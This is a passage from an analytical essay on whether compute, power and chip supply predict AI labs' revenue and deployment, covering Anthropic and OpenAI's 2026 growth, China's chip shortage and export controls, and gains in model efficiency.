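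Benchmark scores would not necessarily have predicted the surge, because You and Bye identified the threshold after seeing the revenue. A forecaster in December 2025 would have had to infer from a better score on coding tests that Anthropic's revenue was about to grow fivefold in five months. Amodei came closest to predicting it. He told a Fortune journalist that month that Anthropic might well pass OpenAI's revenue within a year, and that it was better to have the largest revenue than the largest data center (Fortune, 2026). But as a chief executive, he could see sales data that outsiders couldn't.

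The third quarter of 2026 is the best single test of the two explanations, because capacity and quality seem to have moved in opposite directions. Anthropic's compute spending grew by about 75% from the previous quarter, based on the total of nearly $10 billion that Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its revenue grew by only 45%, after growing by almost 150% in the quarter before. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. Many users disliked several Opus releases, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has risen tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times.

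Other explanations are possible. Companies had begun to limit what their engineers spent on AI, and some people blame a seasonal dip. Understanding AI suggests that demand for coding agents may also be nearing saturation. Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term capacity, so its computing power must have grown less than its spending. But a forecaster who expected revenue to grow in proportion to the extra capacity would have been wrong again, this time because the forecast was too high.

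### Meta and xAI had compute too

Comparing the labs with each other avoids the problem that everything in the industry is growing. Epoch AI's September estimates cover the compute that five labs used for research, training and inference in December 2025, which was before the outcomes in the last column.

| Lab | Compute, December 2025 | 90% range | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Run-rate revenue above $40 billion in August |
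| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Behind the top two in coding agents in May |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Run-rate revenue of $65 billion in July |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta became a large customer of Anthropic |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic |

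OpenAI began the year with almost 50% more compute than Anthropic and over twice the revenue, but by August Anthropic's revenue was about 60% higher than OpenAI's. Accounting explains some of this lead. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through cloud companies, and Epoch AI's figures imply that these companies keep 20% to 40% of those sales. Subtracting their share would reduce Anthropic's total by 10% to 20%, to between $52 billion and $59 billion, which is still more than OpenAI's.

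In the most striking case, Meta's AI lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, by Epoch AI's central estimates, and the parent company owned more than OpenAI rented. Yet Meta has spent heavily on Anthropic's models for its staff, though it has recently encouraged them to use internal alternatives. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, published in May, counts five companies that could afford to develop frontier models and says three of them, including Meta, had little success for the money they spent. It attributes Meta's results to dysfunction and changes of leadership, which satellite images can't show.

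There are reasons to judge Meta less harshly. It moved much of its compute to frontier AI only in late 2025, and a lab needs time to turn chips into a good model. Revenue from AI customers is also a poor measure of Meta's deployment, because its AI earns money partly by making its advertising more effective. That use in advertising is large-scale deployment too, though not of the kind of model people usually mean by frontier AI.

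The evidence is clearer for xAI, because the company itself chose to let another lab use Colossus 1, which made up about half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025. Dwarkesh writes that Google, which rents from the same owner, is reportedly paying $900 million a month for 110,000 newer GPUs, about twice the market rate. xAI could build data centres unusually quickly, but other labs were evidently willing to pay more for the capacity than xAI expected to gain from using it.

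These cases suggest that large-scale deployment requires a lot of compute, but that compute is far from sufficient. Both labs with tens of billions of dollars in revenue probably had a million H100e or more at the start of the year. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are in the same range, so compute alone couldn't have predicted which labs would earn that much. Anthropic's compute grew after its sales rose sharply. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, not far below the $50 billion that OpenAI planned for 2026.

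### The forecasts in *Situational Awareness*

Infrastructure may predict the whole industry better than it predicts a single company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made unusually specific forecasts for infrastructure and revenue in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment, chip production and electricity use to roughly double each year. The largest cluster of chips would grow about 3.2-fold a year, from 100,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to a million in 2026, and the leading company's AI revenue would double every six months.

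A 2025 audit compared these forecasts with public data up to June of that year. The essay gave most of its figures for 2024 and 2026, so the audit estimated its 2025 values by drawing a smooth curve between them.

| Measure | Implied by the essay for 2025 | Audit's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | About $300 billion | About $320 billion planned by four companies |
| AI chips produced | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million |
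| Share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3% to 2.9%, including contracted supply |
| Largest single cluster | About 300,000 H100e | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| Leading company's AI revenue | $10 billion early in the year, $20 billion to $40 billion by December | First target met, but growth several months behind |

Total investment, chips and power were therefore roughly on track, while the largest cluster and revenue lagged. The finding on power is generous because it counts several gigawatts that companies had contracted but were not yet using, and the investment figure includes some spending unrelated to AI. Only Microsoft met the first revenue target, and its $13 billion covered a broad mix of AI products.

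Later data show investment catching up with the essay's forecast of about $500 billion of AI investment for 2026. Five technology companies made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter alone, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The essay also expected a gigawatt cluster with a million H100e in 2026. New Carlisle passed a gigawatt in March, but with only about 690,000 H100e.

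Revenue later made up most of its earlier shortfall. OpenAI passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, just inside the range for December. No AI lab reached the mid-2026 target of $100 billion alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic together were at $105 billion by August. Revenue grew even faster than investment in the year after June 2025, when a reader of the audit might have concluded that the industry was building far more than its customers wanted.

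The infrastructure forecasts were a reasonable guide to the industry's growth, though no one could have used them in 2024 to predict that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. Much of the error comes from trying to pick between the two labs. Together they had about 3.3 GW of power and $30 billion of revenue at the end of 2025, or $9 billion per gigawatt. By August, on the same assumptions about steady growth, they had $15 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt. A forecast based on their combined power would have been too low by a factor of less than two, compared with about four for Anthropic alone.

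## What does China's combination of strong models and scarce chips show?

The choice of indicator matters most for China. China's best models score close to the leading American ones on several tests, and the country generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it has far fewer advanced chips. China would seem roughly level with the United States to an analyst who looked at test scores, ahead to one who looked at electricity and far behind to one who looked at chips.

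### How far behind are Chinese models?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, some people thought the US had lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year.

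China looks further behind when the gap is measured in months. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability, Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every frontier model on the index in that period was American. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about eight months behind. It also assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, and found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

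Estimates of the gap in percentages and in months can both be right. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% comes from a test called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. When the leaders' scores are that close, two points can represent several months of progress.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the choice of test. In August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that by late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind Fable 5.2, partly because Anthropic's model was newer and partly because the revised index included tests on which Chinese models did worse.

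Two careful analysts can agree about the models and still differ by a few months on the gap between them, because an American model seldom has exactly the same score as a given Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to choose a date for comparison. Suppose a Chinese model scores 60 in July, and the best American score was 58 in January and 62 in April. Counting from the January model gives a gap of six months, which is too long, and counting from the April model gives three, which is too short. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and measure how many months apart the lines are.

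The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 had 41 chances to turn a known software flaw into a way of running any code on the target. It never succeeded, while the leading American models succeeded 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. Overall, six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of China's lag in 2026, though the gap is smaller in some kinds of coding.

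### China's share of the world's compute

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk estimated it in spring 2026 by adding up four sources:

| Source | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million |
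| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first and third rows rest mainly on sales data and company reports. The other two come from simulations based on press reports, tender documents and guesses about what nobody has discovered yet. News of a single alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of NVIDIA chips to China raised the estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

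A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that would have been needed to train and serve Chinese models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, though ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is within a factor of ten. A reader pointed to another check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China.

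China's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold. OpenAI used 1.74 million at the end of 2025, about 60% of China's total. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI and China have about the same amount of computing power. This would be consistent with the figures above if the estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

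### Why the chips are scarce

The American government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, using limits on computing speed and network bandwidth. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted chips that had slower networking but about the same computing speed. When the government banned those a year later, NVIDIA designed the H20 to replace them. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that July. China's legal imports of AI chips are therefore mostly ones that NVIDIA designed to fit the rules of the time.

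Chinese factories cannot easily replace the banned chips, because the controls also cover the machines that make them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, lacks the most advanced lithography equipment, so Epoch AI estimates that it fits only about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC fits 224 million with the process used for NVIDIA's Rubin. SMIC also has to discard more of its chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites yields below 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC for comparable chips. Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, temporarily avoided these limits by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company.

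Memory is now the tighter limit. Before American controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese manufacturers, chiefly CXMT, which have only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how little of it rests on Chinese HBM so far:

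| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, no HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100e. NVIDIA will ship about 5.9 million chips, which amount to 23 million H100e because each is much faster. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of NVIDIA's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's margins of error.

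Epoch AI also asks what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It splits the result into two factors:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

For 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or about 200. For 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 100. The lead in usable HBM shrinks quickly because CXMT is expanding and its yields should improve. But NVIDIA's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so Huawei's main problem gradually shifts from scarce memory to slow chips.

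The figure of 73 leaves out the stockpile, smuggled memory and chips without HBM, so it implies a 200-fold gap in compute, much larger than the roughly 25-fold gap expected for 2026. The gap in memory bandwidth, which often matters more than compute for serving users, falls from 71-fold in 2026 to 32-fold in 2028 when counting only Chinese HBM.

Huawei probably won't catch up soon by any of these routes. If it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as NVIDIA. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to make in 2028. These forecasts depend on chip specifications that could change, but the gap is too large for ordinary errors to close.

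Huawei makes only part of China's supply, since other Chinese companies also make chips and many labs use NVIDIA's. But if Huawei's 2026 output were the only compute China added, and NVIDIA's were the only compute added elsewhere, China's share of global compute would fall from 14% to about 8%, so China needs foreign chips to keep its share.

### Plenty of power

Electricity does little to make up for China's shortage of chips. Cheap power helps companies run less efficient chips, but they still have to get the chips. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, and that the supply of advanced chips and memory is what limits the country's computing.

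A rough calculation supports Qian. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the roughly 16,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly has would draw about 23 megawatts. At the same power per chip, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would draw about 2.2 gigawatts. That is roughly what OpenAI's Abilene site and Anthropic's New Carlisle site use together, and very little for China's electricity system, which is the largest in the world.

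Huawei's site at Horinger shows how slowly compute can grow where power is plentiful. Land clearing began in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 report. Epoch checks whether a building is running by looking in satellite images for the coloured streaks left by spinning fans and for water vapour above the cooling towers. It found one building operating in June 2025, a second in May 2026 and a third in August, which brought the site to 81,000 H100e. The world's fifth-largest known site has almost eight times as much compute.

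The second building's structure was complete, apart from some cooling towers, 15 months before the analysts judged it operational. A chip shortage or the missing towers could explain the delay. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e by February 2028, an increase of about three quarters in 18 months. By comparison, the compute of the world's largest known site has been doubling about every seven months.

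### Have Chinese companies had to limit their service?

Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions three days after it launched K3. The company said that 48 hours of demand had pushed it close to capacity, and it promised to admit new subscribers in batches as it added chips, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. A year earlier, Kimi K2 had topped rankings of open models, but Moonshot admitted that it too was very slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

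When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said that service would remain limited until Huawei's Ascend 950PR systems shipped at scale in the second half of the year, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek cut its price in May, well before then, so either more chips arrived early or the shortage was not the only reason for V4-Pro's high price.

In February, Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% for new customers because so many people were signing up, Li and Cash reported for Reuters. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that its API prices had risen by an average of 101% since the start of the year, while its cost per token fell by 80%. A company with spare capacity would have less reason to double its prices as its costs fell. However, Z.ai attributes its growth to better models, which customers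 might pay more for anyway, and its token volume grew more than 40-fold over the same period.

At Alibaba, the shortage affected research instead. Justin Lin, who led development of its Qwen models, said in January that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources," according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. A company that uses its chips to serve customers first can hide a shortage for some time, but its later models may be weaker as a result.

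American companies have run short of capacity too, so a suspended subscription shows only that demand exceeded capacity. Anthropic was rationing Claude in the spring of 2026 while serving far more paying customers than any Chinese lab. Its revenue in the first half of the year was about $16.3 billion, compared with $142 million at Z.ai. Even if Anthropic charged ten times as much as Z.ai for the same work, it would have done more than ten times as much work. This comparison excludes work that other companies did with Z.ai's open-weight models.

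### Ways round the shortage

China's own chips are a poor guide to how many people use Chinese models, mainly because foreign companies can host open-weight models. This hosting does not ease the developer's own chip shortage, and the developer may earn nothing from it.

Renting chips abroad helps Chinese developers. By ChinaTalk's figures, over a third of China's compute is overseas, much of it in Southeast Asia. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. According to Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher cited by Singh, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which American companies are barred from selling to China.

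Washington moved to close this route in November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of compute. The threshold equals only about 750 H100s, and existing operators have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

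The rule's early effects suggest how much Chinese labs relied on rented chips. The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* reports that Moonshot expects the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It adds that capacity inside China could not make up the difference and that Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027. These are anonymous accounts of plans, so the delays may be shorter. But an analyst who counted only chips inside China would have had trouble explaining how Moonshot built K3.

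Chinese hardware can also do more than its peak speed suggests. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash. That would cover the 3 to 10 trillion a day that DeepSeek's paying customers seem to use, though not its free chatbot. One NVIDIA GB300 does about as much as three Ascend 950DTs when running models for users, compared with eight to ten in large training runs.

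The best evidence that Chinese chips can serve a large audience comes from Z.ai. In August, before launching GLM-5.3-Flash, the company offered it anonymously to developers on OpenRouter and another platform, where it handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. That is about 7 billion a minute, almost half the traffic through OpenAI's interface in late March. Z.ai says it served the model's large-scale traffic entirely on Chinese chips.

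The comparison favors Z.ai, because Flash is a small model with 18 billion active parameters, and developers can usually try anonymous models on OpenRouter for free. Z.ai also had to write its own serving software because of the chips' limited memory. Even so, a forecaster who concluded from Huawei's tiny share of world production that Chinese companies could serve only a few users would have been badly wrong.

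Some Chinese companies now design their largest models around weaker chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The claim is plausible because the model uses only about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Cunningham estimates that training took about 10^25 operations and could have finished in 33 days. However, LongCat performs well below the leading models, and according to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their NVIDIA chips for their most important training runs.

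### Did distillation raise the scores?

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may also help explain why Chinese models score higher than the country's compute would suggest. Anthropic said in September it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits architectural changes.

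Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls, so its count is not neutral evidence of how much distillation helped. According to The Decoder, K3's weak cybersecurity results support the allegation. A model trained on a rival's answers might do well on the tasks those answers covered and worse on others. But a lab that spent less effort on cybersecurity would produce the same pattern.

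A better test would be whether Chinese companies slow down when American companies block distillation. The Standard's sources say that stronger safeguards have already delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and slowed Moonshot, which has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If that is right, both companies relied heavily on distillation. But the new limits on rented chips arrived at almost the same time, so a slowdown in 2027 could have either cause.

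tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest separating what Chinese labs could achieve alone from what they derive from American models and chips. For deployment the distinction has a simpler consequence. Distillation can raise a model's score, but serving the finished model takes as many chips as it would have without distillation.

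### How Heim's forecast turned out

Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but on Epoch AI's index no Chinese model reached the frontier that year, and the gap never fell below four months. K3 came closest to matching American models, in July 2026, but only on some tests.

Heim was closer to right in predicting that scarce compute would limit China's deployment. Moonshot and DeepSeek both had good models that they could not offer freely, and both blamed a chip shortage. The forecast is harder to judge by use outside China, because foreign companies host Chinese models on chips that the export controls don't affect. Someone who judged by OpenRouter's rankings could reasonably conclude that China was deploying AI very widely.

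Electricity was the most misleading indicator, because it put China ahead of the United States by two to one when chips were the limit. Benchmark scores were a better guide, but K3's results could have suggested that Moonshot could now compete for the same customers as OpenAI, which proved wrong within three days. Counting only Chinese-made chips underestimates China's capacity, because they supply only about a third of its compute. The total of 2.8 million H100e, which includes rented and smuggled chips, comes closest to explaining both the strong models and the suspended subscriptions. It is also the most uncertain figure, and may already be too high because of the new American rule.

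## Can more efficient models make the physical limits matter less?

The main technical objection to forecasting deployment from infrastructure is that a company that can't get more chips can try to do more with the ones it has. A large data centre takes years to build, but a more efficient model, or better software for running it, can raise output on the same hardware within days.

The objection starts from an identity:

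useful output = physical compute × efficiency

where efficiency is the useful work done per unit of compute. Growth rates multiply in the same way. A company that triples its compute in a year and also completes four times as many tasks per unit of compute ends up with 12 times the output. A forecaster who followed only its power and chips would expect three times. If the company kept tripling its hardware every year, it would need another 15 months to get the missing factor of four from construction.

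More efficient models need less computation for the same work. How this affects deployment depends on whether the saving is in training or in inference, and on whether rivals get it too.

### Savings in training and savings in inference

Suppose a lab has a million H100e and uses a quarter of them to serve users and the rest for research and development. If it halves the computation behind each answer, it can give twice as many answers. Halving the computation in its final training run would increase serving capacity far less. At OpenAI in 2024, final training took 9.6% of research and development compute. With the same share, the lab would free about 36,000 H100e, enough to raise its serving capacity by 14%. If all its experiments also needed half the computation, it would free 375,000 H100e in total and could serve two and a half times as many users.

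When training becomes more efficient, labs seem to prefer training better models to using less compute. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, even though the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen quickly.

The main methods save different things:

| Method | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
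| Sparse models | Less arithmetic per token | Less arithmetic per token, but the same memory |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Faster on chips that support it | Faster, with less memory |
| Distillation into a smaller model | An extra training run | Less arithmetic and memory |
| Better data and training methods | Less compute for the same performance | Cheaper only if a smaller model becomes good enough |
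| Better serving software | No effect on the main run | More tokens from each chip |

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of training data, and inference takes two per token. Sparse models reduce the total arithmetic for both by using only some of their parameters for each token, whereas dense models use them all. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, so it needs about 3% of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. The saving at equal capability is smaller, because a dense model of that size would probably be more capable. The server also has to keep all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory, so sparse models help more with a shortage of logic chips than with a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

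Lower precision reduces the memory a model's parameters take up. V4-Pro's parameters would fill 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each and 0.8 terabytes at four. The number of bytes fetched limits how fast a model can write for one user, so going from 16 bits to four raises the maximum speed fourfold. But rounding the numbers too coarsely makes a model less accurate, and there is little room below four bits, so this source of savings will probably run out before the others.

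A company can also use distillation on its own models, training a small model on a large model's answers and giving most customers the small one. It still has to train the large model first, so distillation saves more compute on inference than on research.

Efficiency gains from better training methods vary widely in size. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives most weight to the Transformer, a network design that replaced an older type in 2017 and 2018 and whose advantage grows with scale. In 2022, researchers corrected a mistaken rule for dividing training compute between parameters and data. A forum reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* adds recent examples from published work, including Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters that roughly halves the compute needed for training.

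Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that models have improved mainly because developers added more and better data, including practice problems with checkable answers and examples written by paid experts. It estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. If that argument is right, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from spending on data, including spending on compute to generate it.

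Reducing the computation needed to train a model can also increase the computation needed to run it, and vice versa. A developer can train a small model for longer than is ideal so that it takes less computation to run. Reasoning models often do the reverse, reaching a high score with less training but using more computation to write thousands of extra tokens for each answer.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

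*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the usual estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. To compare AI models that had not been run on the same benchmarks, the paper fits a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which gives each AI model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year.

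They then assumed that capability grows with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k without mixing in better algorithms, they used families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed C fell by a factor of

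e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which family sets the value of k:

| Model family | k | Yearly reduction in training compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also made an estimate using only the models with the best algorithms at each date, leaving out those that reached the frontier mainly through heavy spending. This gave progress of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Both figures assume that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, which they could not test with their data.

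By the same equation, hardware and better algorithms each account for about half of the frontier's yearly gain. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds 0.168 × ln(5), or about 0.27 units, and better algorithms add 0.30. With the Llama 3.1 value of k, algorithms would account for two thirds.

### How fast does inference get cheaper?

Published rates of improvement are higher for inference, and even less certain. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. A $10 task would cost $1.11 a year later at the slowest rate and about a cent at the fastest.

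Neither rate would be safe for forecasting capacity. A price can fall because the seller accepts a lower margin, or because it buys newer chips, which an infrastructure estimate may already have counted. The studies also track an old level of performance, so a provider whose customers move to the newest model, as many do, may see little of the saving.

Savings on a model already in service are smaller but easier to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the company's serving software, which cut total serving costs by 20%, and that other changes raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. If cost is proportional to chip time, a 20% cut allows 25% more work on the same hardware, and the two gains together would allow about 44% more if they don't overlap. Without these gains, a company with a gigawatt of inference capacity would need hundreds of additional megawatts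 to do that much more work.

Replacing a model with a more efficient one can save more. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes Terra, a mid-range model that matches the earlier GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. OpenAI credits changes to both its models and the way it runs them. If computation fell as much as the price, every customer who moves from GPT-5.5 to Terra frees half the capacity they were using.

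### Kaplan's figures on Claude

Outsiders have often estimated a model's training compute from the size of its developer's data centres. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence that these estimates had been too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

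A training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100s about 39 days. That is about a tenth of the computing capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to roughly a million H100s. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. That is at least five times as many as most of the 2026 Claude models used, yet xAI later rented a data centre to Anthropic.

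In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could be exceptions that used more than 10^26. Those are Anthropic's strongest models, so the largest training runs may still matter most for the most capable models. But the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, so Anthropic did not get under the limit by leaving out a compute-heavy step.

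IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded from the same data that most of the year's Claude models would fall below California's legal threshold for a frontier model. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June. McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals but concedes that it can't see their data.

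Models can become more capable without better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In Kaplan's comparison of older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than its o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning made much of the difference, but it also uses compute, as does o3's long reasoning before it answers. These results are therefore stronger evidence against judging models by their pretraining than against counting chips.

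The nonprofit evaluator METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration. Its researchers' best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. The finding may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

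OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The two companies' accounts are compatible, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A lab with more chips can test more ideas, even if the model it releases needs only a tenth of those chips for a few weeks.

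A forecaster's largest error would come from assuming that a lab uses its biggest site for one training run. New Carlisle had about 690,000 H100e in March 2026. Three months of training there at 30% utilisation would take about 1.6 × 10^27 operations, at least 16 times what Anthropic used for most of its models that year. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a 16-fold overestimate of compute adds 0.47 capability units to the forecast, or about ten months of progress at the frontier. The forecaster might also underestimate algorithmic progress. The two errors would then partly cancel, so a forecast of capability from infrastructure can be about right even when its account of the training is wrong.

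This problem affects forecasts of deployment less, because Kaplan's figures are about training. A Claude model that took fewer operations to train doesn't necessarily take less computation to run.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

Nearly two years earlier, investors had confused training costs with the demand for chips. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, put the final training run at 2.79 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

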